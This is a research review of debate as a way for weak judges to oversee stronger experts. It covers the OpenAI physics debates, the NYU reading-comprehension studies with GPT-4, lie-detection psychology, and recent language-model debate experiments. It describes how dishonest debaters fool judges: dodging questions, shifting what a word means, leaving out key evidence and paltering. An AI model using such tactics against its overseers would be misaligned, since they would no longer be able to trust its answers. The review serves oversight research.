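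Waiting lets the second debater adapt its answer to the evidence. With waiting, the first debater named the right digit less often, 88.1% of the time compared with 93.8%, which fits the 2018 result. Each figure comes from a single trained judge, so small differences in the table mean little. The timing hardly mattered once the judge could see the named digits.

Irving and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by assigning one player to lie. In the training they propose, both debaters are free to defend the same answer. If both commit early to the right answer, the answer is still right, but the judge may learn very little about why. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* therefore recommends the late commitment rule for the second debater and suggests trying it in more realistic debates.

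### Adding words to the pictures

In the MNIST game, a player has to reveal a pixel on every turn, and a pixel can't be vague because it has one position and one brightness. The closest a player can come to evasion is revealing an unhelpful pixel. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to stop a liar from switching answers, but it didn't test dodging a question or using one phrase in two senses. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the MNIST results promising and asked whether debate's central assumption would hold for statements that are harder to check.

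The cat-or-dog game reintroduces language by having the players describe the hidden photograph in words. Each player can reveal only one genuine pixel. They can also draw rectangles on a blank background that the judge sees.

In the example from Irving and colleagues, Bob falsely claims that the cat's green eye is a blade of grass. Alice would gain nothing by revealing the green pixel, because both of them agree that it is green. Instead, she looks at the top or bottom of the rectangle, where the colour would be different if Bob were right.

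If Bob now says that the top edge is green, he has made a claim about a particular pixel, which Alice can reveal to win. If he admits that the edge isn't green, he has to explain, consistently with everything else he has said, why his blade of grass is the size and shape of an eye. Cross-examination is supposed to force a liar into the same choice between committing to a claim and contradicting himself, but here Alice can also settle the argument by revealing a pixel.

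One pixel each is enough because a player who declines to use it concedes the point. Exposing a single false colour wins Bob the game, so he has no reason to save his pixel. If Alice describes fifty pixels and he challenges none of them, the judge can therefore treat all fifty descriptions as true and learn much more about the picture than two pixels could show. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses a similar restriction in its formal model of debate, where the judge can verify any elementary feature of the world, but only one per debate.

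This only works for claims that a pixel can settle. If Bob agrees with Alice about every colour and disputes only what the colours depict, the judge has to decide from general knowledge of cats and dogs. Bob could also say that the area is blurred and he can't tell what it is. Alice would then have no false colour to expose, and the judge would have to decide whether Bob was being evasive.

Irving and colleagues played this game only informally and left a formal experiment to later work. They suggested assigning the two sides at random, since both players might otherwise choose to be honest. They also proposed a version with a Wikipedia page that the judge can't see, where the debaters can reveal one word instead of one pixel.

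## Debates between human experts

A person arguing in words can dodge a question or change what a phrase means, which a program revealing pixels can't do. Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving saw people do both in debates about physics problems at OpenAI in 2019, and they invented cross-examination and several other rules in response. Their reports describe evasion in detail but contain few numbers. A later study at New York University measured how often human judges reached the right verdict, but its debates had no cross-examination or recursion.

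### Physics problems and lay judges

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one problem, which many people get wrong, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. The level stays the same, because the cube pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.

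One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters understood the problem and the judge didn't, just as a future AI system might understand things its supervisor doesn't. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics questions because physics concepts confuse judges, and debate would eventually have to overcome that difficulty.

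Good questions were hard to find. The team dropped one about a slinky because videos clearly showed what the slinky did, but none of the debaters could explain why. Other questions proved unusable when the team started inventing arguments for the wrong answer and noticed that it was defensible on a fair reading of the question.

The team originally planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with and without a debate. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. If honesty has the built-in advantage that the theory predicts, judges should almost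 always be right, and checking this takes far fewer debates than measuring a small improvement.

For the later trials, Barnes and Christiano used a short test to select judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They also appointed a "question-definer", who explained the wording of a problem without seeing the debate, so that debaters would not spend time arguing about what the question meant.

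### How liars won free-text debates

In theory, the honest debater picks out the flaw in the liar's case and the debate then focuses on it. In the early free-text debates, the liar could often prevent this by ignoring a question. The judge had trouble remembering which objections had been answered, so ignoring one did the liar little harm. Liars also pretended to misunderstand questions or complained that they were too vague. In many debates, both sides just repeated their best argument in slightly different words.

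In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The liar asked in reply what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. The honest debater now had these questions to deal with and still had no answer to the original one.

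Liars also gained an advantage when they chose how to approach the problem. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a liar's misleading breakdown of the problem than when they built a case themselves. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern about the difference between building and attacking a case in competitive policy debate. The team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, argue for their own answer and attack the other's.

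Barnes and colleagues also considered precommitment and more formal styles of argument. These made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a liar who had committed to a sentence could still interpret it in whatever way suited the current challenge.

### Structured rounds

The team tried to prevent evasion mainly by breaking a debate into rounds of short claims and objections. Each new round had to address one disputed objection from the last, so a liar could no longer change the subject. In 2019, the team let the liar choose which objection to pursue, to test whether the rules still worked under unfavourable conditions.

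Under recursion, Bob could still mislead with true claims, for example by making a case for Bali that leaves out the passport, because no single claim was worth challenging. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything in that round. Alice can make this question the subject of the next round and explain there what Bob left out.

They also stopped asking whether individual claims were true, because a claim's truth can be hard to define. "The King of France is bald" is arguably neither true nor false, since France has no king. Under the revised rules, debaters compared two answers to each question, and the judge decided which was better.

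Under the 2019 rules, if a debate ended with no objection in dispute, judges had to assume that they would probably have accepted the objections the debaters had conceded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong. Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning and raises an objection that he would win 20% of the time. If Alice contests it, the whole debate depends on it, so she has an 80% chance of winning. If she can concede it and still win 85% of the time, she should concede, and the judge then treats a probably bad objection as a probably good one. The researchers had not settled what judges should infer instead, because the right inference depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect judges to infer.

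### The iceberg in numbers

Short claims are more ambiguous than long ones, so the 250-character limit made equivocation easier, as in the iceberg debate. Suppose an iceberg contains 1,000 cm³ of ice weighing 920 g and a 500 cm³ air bubble, 300 cm³ of which is below the waterline. The iceberg floats when it pushes aside 920 cm³ of water. Then the air escapes and water replaces it.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
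|---|---|---|
| Ice | 620 cm³ | 920 cm³ |
| Air | 300 cm³ | 0 |
| **Total** | **920 cm³** | **920 cm³** |

Bob claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and the tub overflows. The ice does take up 300 cm³ more below the waterline, but the tub overflows only if the total volume below the waterline increases, and it doesn't. Alice could try to explain briefly that Bob used "displacement" in two senses. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even though volume is a fairly simple concept for a judge.

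Under cross-examination, Bob has to choose a row of the table. If he chooses the ice, the increase is real but doesn't raise the water, and if he chooses the total, there is no increase. If he refuses to choose, Alice can only show the judge that he is being unhelpful.

### Payments and probabilities

In another version of the rules, the honest and dishonest debaters had equal chances of choosing the next question. The dishonest debater could then pick the same question every time he got to choose, and the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

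Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a few points to choose the next subject. When a round ends, each debater announces whether they want to choose. If only one does, that debater chooses. If both do, one is picked at random, and if neither does, the debate ends. It isn't obvious how many points to deduct. If the deduction is too small, a liar can keep the debate looping, and if it is too large, an honest debater may lose too many points to follow a real flaw to the end.

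The last changes dealt with uncertainty. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, so that they would no longer benefit from overconfidence. Suppose one debater claims to be 99.99% sure and the other correctly claims to be 98% sure. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater gains 0.03 bits relative to the other when the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false. Since the claim is false 2% of the time, overconfidence loses an average of about 0.12 bits per claim.

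Debaters also had to account for how claims depend on each other. If Alice knows that either A or B is false but not which, giving each a 50% chance of being true still allows both to be true. Under the rules, she therefore also gives the probability of B assuming A is true, which she can put at 0%.

None of this helped against an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find. Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was fairly sure that they would squirt equally far, at least without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she played the liar and used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther, she couldn't find the mistake as the honest debater.

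### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the OpenAI team designed two substitutes.

In the backtracking version, the debaters tell each other as much as possible in advance about what they mean. If Bob gives an answer that Alice didn't expect, the debate goes back to the point where the disputed term first appeared. Bob commits to his answer, Alice can change her moves, and they continue from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters were able to predict every answer they needed, which has the same effect as making them commit in advance. However, a losing debater could keep backtracking forever, so the method needs both debaters to act in good faith.

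The other version uses teams of two. Bob's partner leaves the room at the start. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to what happened later in the debate, she can challenge it:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate up to the statement that Alice asked about, along with any notes Bob made on what he meant, and answers the same question.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers.
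3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

An honest Bob should give much the same answer as his partner, so Alice's partner can only guess between them. If Bob changed his story, the two answers should differ in a predictable way. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they published it, and readers soon found ways to exploit it. A random guess is right half the time, so even if a wrong guess loses the debate, any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should challenge. A liar with a 10% chance of winning could raise it to 50% by challenging an honest opponent. A team could also challenge just to let its second player read the debate.

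One reader proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question. Bob and his partner both answer it, and Alice wins if they disagree. Another reader pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to always answer "yes". A possible fix is to ask one of them whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. But this works only if they can't tell which version they were given, and it limits Alice to questions that are easy to reverse. She could also word the question so that a "yes" supports her own case. A dishonest questioner could exploit the rule by asking something so obscure that two honest partners would probably answer differently.

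Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version that involves no guessing. The teammate reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination questions in the debater's place. This rewards a debater for writing clear notes about what each statement means.

Some of these problems disappear when the debaters are language models. With real copies, nobody has to guess who wrote an answer, and no human partner learns anything by reading the transcript. Always answering "yes" and asking abstruse questions still work, because neither exploit depends on the debaters being human.

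Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They did not publish a controlled comparison of debates with and without it. Neither of the team's two reports states how often judges reached the right verdict, and the 90% figure was a target. The same small group was inventing the rules and looking for ways around them, which helps to find failures but is a poor way to measure how common they are. The trials are therefore strong evidence that evasion and equivocation work against human judges in free-text debates, but only weak evidence that cross-examination stops them.

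### Stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured judges' accuracy through sandwiching. A non-expert supervises an expert, and researchers who know the right answers check how close the non-expert gets to expert performance. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes sandwiching as the dominant way to test supervision methods, because progress is hard to measure on questions nobody can answer yet.

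The experts' only advantage in this study was that they had read a science fiction story the judge had not. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Each debate offered a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The 19 participants, most of them students on the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software checked and highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round, could ask questions or demand evidence, and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater,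 so the judge received as much material as in a debate.

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who gave both answers 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in place of the human experts.

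| Experts | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% of the time with one adviser (consultancy), and they read about a third less text in the debates. Under the scoring rule, only the human debates did better than giving both answers 50% and stopping. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or p = 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the study, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions. An advantage for debate seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

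Parrish and colleagues had used QuALITY questions in two studies in 2022 and found that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Their judges could read the story for 90 seconds, and their debaters presented arguments with at most one round of refutation. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their own results differed. A judge who has skimmed the story may pay little attention to the debaters. A debater who knows that the exchange is about to end has less reason to avoid claims that the opponent could refute. The 2022 judges also couldn't ask the debaters for clarification. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

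### An adviser who leaves out the next line

Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts and found that in 52% of those from consultancies (roughly 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

They published the transcripts of a debate and a consultancy that both asked why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells weapons to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The wrong answer has strong support in the text, because Pashkov says during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

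The honest debater opened with the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. The judge still put 70% on the wrong answer, thinking that this evidence didn't mention weapons, but later admitted that it did. In the third round, the honest debater showed that Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge noticed that all this evidence comes later in the story than the liar's and that the liar had not contested it, and finished 99% sure of the right answer.

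The consultancy lasted eleven rounds. The dishonest adviser was friendly, answered nearly every question and supplied long passages from the story. When the judge asked what someone defending the other answer would quote, the adviser gave the line about the Cubans' arrest but stopped mid-sentence, saying he had run out of space and could highlight the rest next turn. The Cubans' complaint about being framed comes about twenty words after that point. The judge next asked for a plot summary, and the adviser never returned to the passage. The judge finished with 60% confidence in the wrong answer and remarked that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

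Michael and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it shows why a consistency rule might not help, but not how often such omissions occur. The adviser didn't look evasive and never contradicted himself about the arrest, and a copy of him could have said the same things about it. To expose him, the judge needed to know which line to ask for, and the honest debater knew this because he had read the story.

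Judges developed ways to question a lone adviser. They asked for the text surrounding a quotation, for randomly chosen parts of the story, or for evidence against the other answer. Asking for evidence in favour of the other answer was less useful, because a liar could say there was none. A dishonest adviser who had to explain an unfamiliar passage could also contradict themselves. This questioning worked in some consultancies, but Michael and colleagues expect it to be harder with larger bodies of evidence or more skilful advisers.

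Human advisers quoted more of the story per round than a pair of debaters did. Consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for debates. Michael and colleagues think this is because a judge has little reason to believe an adviser's unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim that the opponent doesn't refute gains some credibility even without a quotation.

### What happened to debaters who lied

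Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because an honest person can misread a story. They instead told judges to decide only which answer was right. Judges mostly ruled against debaters caught in obvious lies anyway.

This informal penalty sometimes hurt the honest side. Some liars persuaded the judge that the honest debater had lied, some honest debaters lost credibility through real mistakes, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed like a good tactic. In 8% of the debates that were judged wrongly, which is only about two debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. An automatic penalty would have made such cases harder for the judge to get right.

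In a debate about another story, *Rx*, the judge overlooked an inconsistency. The question asked for the specialties of two doctors, which are medicine and surgery in the story, but the two answers on offer were "blood, brain" and "unknown". The debater assigned "blood, brain" admitted that both answers were wrong and quoted the passage that proved it. The opponent first claimed that the doctors split their tasks equally and later said that one did more of the work. The judge found the debate confusing and chose "unknown" by default, which matched the answer key. A rule that punished contradictions would have reversed the verdict, but the result would have been no better because neither answer was true.

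Evasion by the dishonest debater doesn't appear among the main causes of error in the debates. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 21% the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other. Only 8% involved a question that depended on slight differences in meaning.

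These were free-text debates, the format that had failed at OpenAI. The OpenAI judges could also talk to the debaters, so letting judges ask questions probably doesn't explain the difference. Verified quotations may be part of the explanation, because they give the judge details that can be checked without trusting anyone. The questions were also easier to settle with quotations, since a judge can learn from a quotation what Pashkov did with the invoice, but not what displacement means.

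The New York debates may not have gone better than the OpenAI team's. Their judges' 84% accuracy would have missed the OpenAI team's target of over 90%, although Michael and colleagues estimate that flawed questions limited the highest achievable score to about 92.5%. The better half of the New York judges were right at least 90% of the time. Neither team tried both formats on the same questions, so these results can't show how much cross-examination or recursion would have helped in New York.

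### From people to language models

GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the human experts. In the debate about *The Cool War*, both copies of GPT-4 quoted the same line about causing a disturbance round after round, until the judge called the exchange circular and ended the debate with 65% confidence in the right answer. Across the debates, 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% of the text that human debaters quoted.

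GPT-4 was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, probably because they noticed its clumsy lies. Human advisers were much more deceptive, which is why judges did worse with them than with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow as models became more skilful. That was a reasonable guess, but it rested on comparing one model with people, who differ from it in many ways. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so its failures here are poor evidence of what current models can do.

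The New York team took nearly a year from the start of the pilots to produce results from 413 sessions. They expected experiments with AI debaters to be much faster. They recommended training models to debate against themselves before an AI judge, while people continue to correct that judge on new subjects. Later experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges, so researchers can run far more debates and question real copies of a debater.

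## Whether people notice dodged questions and contradictions

Liars in the OpenAI physics debates often got away with ignoring a question, but the team did not publish how often judges failed to notice. Psychologists who showed people staged political debates found that listeners often miss a dodge that stays close to the subject. Others, who had police trainees interview mock suspects, found that contradicting a known fact is good evidence of lying, but contradicting one's own earlier statement is much weaker evidence.

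### Answering a different question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, showed 333 people a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. The second speaker gave the same answer, about universal health care, in every version, but some viewers heard him asked about health care and others about illegal drug use. Afterwards, viewers picked the topic of the question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror.

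When the question was about health care, 85% of viewers picked health care as its topic. When the question was about drugs, only 45% remembered this, and 40% believed it had been about health care. The answer was clear enough that 94% of 48 other people, who read it without watching the debate, matched it to the health care question.

Viewers' recall depended heavily on what they were attending to. Of those told to notice how much they liked the speakers, only 25% recalled the drugs question, the rate expected from random guessing. The figure was 39% among viewers given no particular instruction and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers were answering. Rogers and Norton think people normally attend to whether they like a speaker, which leaves little attention for whether he has answered. Viewers who had voted in the 2008 presidential election did no better than those who hadn't.

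In two further experiments, with 243 and 275 people, listeners also rated the speaker's honesty, trustworthiness, likeability and competence. One experiment added a question about the War on Terror, which has little to do with health care. The other added a version in which the speaker answered the right question but stumbled over his words.

| Experiment | What the speaker did | Listeners who recalled the question | Average rating (1 to 6) |
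|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Dodged the drugs question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Dodged the War on Terror question | 70% | 2.75 |
| Third | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered the question haltingly | 84% | 2.78 |
| Third | Dodged the drugs question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |

The third experiment used the same drugs clip as the first, but 67% of its viewers recalled the question, compared with 39% of the uninstructed viewers in the first. The rate at which people miss a dodge in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

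The ratings matter more for debate, because a judge has to notice a dodge and also mark the debater down for it. Dodging the drugs question did not significantly lower the speaker's rating in either experiment. Dodging the War on Terror question did, and listeners who remembered that question rated him much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49). Listeners who remembered the drugs question rated him about the same as those who had forgotten it (a correlation of 0.08). Some may have remembered the question without noticing that he had avoided it, or may have thought health care was a reasonable thing to bring up.

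In the constructed example about refusals, Bob's best strategy depended on e, the probability that the judge would punish him for refusing to answer. These ratings suggest that e could be very low when he fluently answers a related question instead, although rating a speaker is different from judging a debate. They also suggest that honest debaters could be at a disadvantage, because the speaker who stumbled while answering the actual question scored lower than the one who dodged it smoothly, and an honest debater working through a difficult question may well stumble.

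In the fourth experiment, with 288 viewers, Rogers and Norton displayed the question on the screen while the speaker answered. Recall of the drugs question rose from 39% to 88%. But broadcasters often display a vague summary such as "the economy", and Rogers and Norton point out that this could help a dodger whose answer fits the summary but not the question. They did not report ratings for this experiment, so it is unclear whether viewers who remembered the question thought less of the man who dodged it.

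### Misleading with true statements

A speaker can dodge a question without saying anything false. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) studied negotiators who palter, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose Alice asks Bob whether the passport will arrive before the trip. Bob replies that the office offers an expedited service and that thousands of travellers have used it this year. Both statements could be true, but the judge may wrongly conclude from them that the passport will arrive in time. Paltering differs from leaving something out because the speaker's own statements mislead the judge.

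Rogers and colleagues found that paltering can help negotiators get more out of a deal. It also seems to be common. Time magazine reported that more than half of the business executives in one of the researchers' studies admitted to it.

The published version, *Artful Paltering* (2017), contains two pilot studies and six experiments. One of its co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her collaborators record who handled the data, three of the other four co-authors say she helped collect data for one pilot study and none of the experiments. The fourth did not know. The 2014 version drew on a pilot study for its claim that paltering is common, so the claim may be less secure than the experimental results.

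Consistency rules don't help Alice much here, just as they didn't against Bob's one-sided but true case for Bali. She has to supply the missing fact herself. Negotiators often don't know enough to do this, but an honest debater should.

### Asking before showing the evidence

Police interviews are closer to cross-examination, because the interviewer can choose questions that make a lie easier to expose. Choosing them well seems to take more than experience. In the first of four studies in Hartwig's *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), 30 police officers with an average of 22 years' service each interviewed a student who might have taken part in a mock drug deal. The officers could ask whatever they liked, but they judged correctly whether the student was lying 56.7% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Their accuracy was the same when they watched a recording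 of a colleague's interview.

Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and their colleagues then tested what happens when an interviewer holds back a known fact until the suspect has given an account. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others visited the same shop on an innocent errand that involved touching the briefcase. Witnesses and fingerprints therefore placed both groups at the scene, but only the thieves had a reason to hide that they had been there.

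When the interviewer disclosed this evidence at the start, the thieves worked it into their stories, and people who watched the interviews judged only a little over 40% of them correctly. When the interviewer disclosed it at the end, the thieves were more likely to leave out the shop and the briefcase or deny having been near them, and observers judged slightly over 60% correctly.

The technique, which Hartwig calls the strategic use of evidence, adds carefully planned questions to the late disclosure:

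1. The interviewer asks for a free account without mentioning the evidence.
2. The interviewer asks specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing it. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove.
3. The interviewer discloses the evidence at the end.

Hartwig's team taught this to 41 police trainees in about three hours, while another 41 interviewed in their own way. All of the trainees had read the case file, and each interviewed one suspect.

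| Trainees | Liars judged to be lying | Truth tellers believed | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Without training | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

With only 41 interviews in each group, the accuracy of trained interviewers could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The difference between the groups is still too large to be explained by chance. Innocent suspects benefited as much as the interviewers did. Most of them described what had happened, and their accounts agreed with the evidence, so a trained interviewer had little reason to doubt them.

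The training made liars contradict the evidence more often and taught the trainees to look for these contradictions. Trained interviewers tended to disbelieve the suspects who contradicted the evidence most, while untrained interviewers showed no significant tendency to do so. The experiment can't show how much each effect of the training contributed. In the shop experiment, where the observers had no training, late disclosure improved accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

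Later laboratory work supports the effect on liars. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022) cites Brimbal and Luke's estimate that, under this technique, liars and truth tellers differ by 1.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.32) in how much they contradict the evidence. The paper compares this gap to the height difference between men and women.

### What liars do when they expect it

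The technique works because the suspect doesn't know what the interviewer knows. A suspect who expects a trap can tell more of the truth and lie only about the part that matters. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) tested this by telling some mock suspects about the tactics before their interviews. Guilty suspects who were warned became more forthcoming, though only to a fairly small degree and not as much as innocent suspects.

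Suspects also adapt during an interview. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* reports an experiment in which 300 people carried out a three-phase mock espionage mission, with tasks such as stealing documents or collecting a hidden audio recorder. Those who convinced the interviewer of their innocence could enter a lottery for 500 Swedish kronor. The interviewer had evidence about the first two phases and none about the third. In one version, whenever a suspect's statement conflicted with the evidence, the interviewer immediately asked for an explanation without accusing the suspect of lying. These suspects changed their strategy during the interview and revealed more new information than suspects who were asked direct questions without being presented with any evidence.

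This is encouraging for interviewers who want information, since suspects who have been caught out begin to assume that the interviewer knows more than they have let on. It is less useful for identifying liars by their contradictions, because a liar who reveals more of the truth contradicts the evidence less. A competent dishonest debater would also tell the truth about everything except one decisive point.

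### Honest people contradict themselves too

In most debates, the contradiction Alice can quote is between two of Bob's statements. In *The inconsistent suspect*, Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag distinguish contradictions within one statement, between separate statements by the same person, between statements by different members of a group, and between a statement and the evidence. How strongly a contradiction indicates lying depends on its type.

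*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combined 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Within a single statement, liars were slightly more inconsistent than truth tellers, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. The data were only about twice as likely under a real effect as under no effect. Between separate statements by the same person, the results strongly favoured no difference between liars and truth tellers.

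A rough calculation shows how often a judge who penalises inconsistency would wrongly rule against honest speakers. Suppose inconsistency follows a bell curve with the same spread among liars and truth tellers, and the judge rules against anyone above the midpoint between the two averages. If the averages differ by 1.83 standard deviations, as they do for contradictions with the evidence, the judge catches 82% of liars and wrongly rules against 18% of truth tellers. If they differ by only 0.22, the judge does little better than chance, catching 54% of liars and wrongly ruling against 46% of truth tellers.

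An honest witness reconstructs an event from memory at each telling, so details change, disappear or come back. A liar can just repeat the earlier version. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* notes that good liars may therefore be more consistent than truth tellers. It also describes inconsistency as the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone. Judges will therefore probably count a contradiction against a speaker, but they may do so whether or not it is evidence of error or lying.

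Better questions may make self-contradictions more useful for detecting deception. The thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* found that liars try to keep their statements consistent unless the interviewer uses techniques designed to bring out differences between liars and truth tellers. It also found that knowing the reported event well helps both groups stay consistent, which is a problem if both debaters know the subject thoroughly.

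### How far this applies to AI debate

In an AI debate, Alice can point out a dodge by quoting her question next to Bob's reply. Rogers and Norton similarly displayed the question on the screen, but they had no stake in how viewers rated the speaker, whereas Alice wants to win. Bob can also accuse her of dodging when she hasn't. The organisers could instead display the exact wording of each open question beside the reply, which might work better because the reminder wouldn't depend on either debater.

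The interview results apply less well to debate, because Bob usually knows the evidence. In a debate about a story, he has read the same passages as Alice. A copy of Bob saved before Alice quotes a passage doesn't know which one she will choose, but it can still invent an account that fits all of them. The small effect of warning suspects may also be a poor guide to debate, because they had one warning before one interview, while a debater in training would meet the same tactic thousands of times.

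Copies remove two of the reasons why self-contradiction is a poor sign of lying in people. A copy of Bob can't stay consistent by repeating what another copy said, because he has no memory of it. An honest model that can reread the text doesn't have to reconstruct it from a fading memory. Copies also allow a test that police interviewers can't run on a suspect. Alice can ask one copy of Bob her question, then show a second copy the awkward fact before asking it the same question. If Bob already knew the fact, seeing it gives him no honest reason to change his answer.

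## Debates between language models

Researchers can easily copy a language model and question the copies, so they could run the same debates with and without cross-examination and compare how often the judge is right. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for cross-examination, precommitment or a penalty on contradictions. The experiments of 2023 to 2026 mostly compare debate with a single adviser (consultancy) or with an unaided judge. They test when debate helps a weak judge and what models learn when rewarded for winning, so they provide only indirect evidence about consistency rules.

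### Rules that apply in every condition

Some of these experiments include a consistency rule but have no debates without it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, wrote a solution and another, the critic, assessed it. The critic had to decide whether it agreed before either model made a speech, and neither could switch positions afterwards. This form of precommitment applied in all the debates.

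*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to follow one coherent line of argument. For example, a debater assigned the claim that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit the ambiguity of language and end up expressing the same view in different words. The lone advisers followed the same requirement, so the experiment can't show what difference it made.

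*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a commitment rule. It used expert-level exam questions on which two models gave different answers, one of them right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In the other condition, called disagreement resolution, the two models tried to find the right answer together. On each turn they looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed (the crux), then either kept their own answer or adopted the other's. A weaker judge read the exchange and chose an answer.

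Judges were right 49.2% of the time after the locked debates and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Random guessing between the two answers would have been right 50% of the time, so the locked debates did not help these judges.

This is not clear evidence against precommitment, because the conditions differed in the models' goals as well as their freedom to switch. The debaters were trying to win, while the other pairs were trying to agree. When a pair agreed, the judge had little left to decide, so accuracy depended mainly on whether the models had settled on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for both methods. If models can switch, a persuasive, dishonest model that never gives way might talk the honest one into agreeing, and the judge will then see both supporting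 a false answer.

The 2018 rule against switching answers is meant to stop a losing debater from avoiding defeat by changing its answer, but the debaters in disagreement resolution had no incentive to do that. The result does suggest that the rule can be harmful when a debater has made an honest mistake, because the debater has to keep defending it. A better test of the rule would keep both models adversarial and vary only whether they may switch answers.

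### How consistent an honest model would have to be

How often cross-examination would penalise an honest debater depends on how often its copies disagree. Nobody seems to have published that rate for current models in debates.

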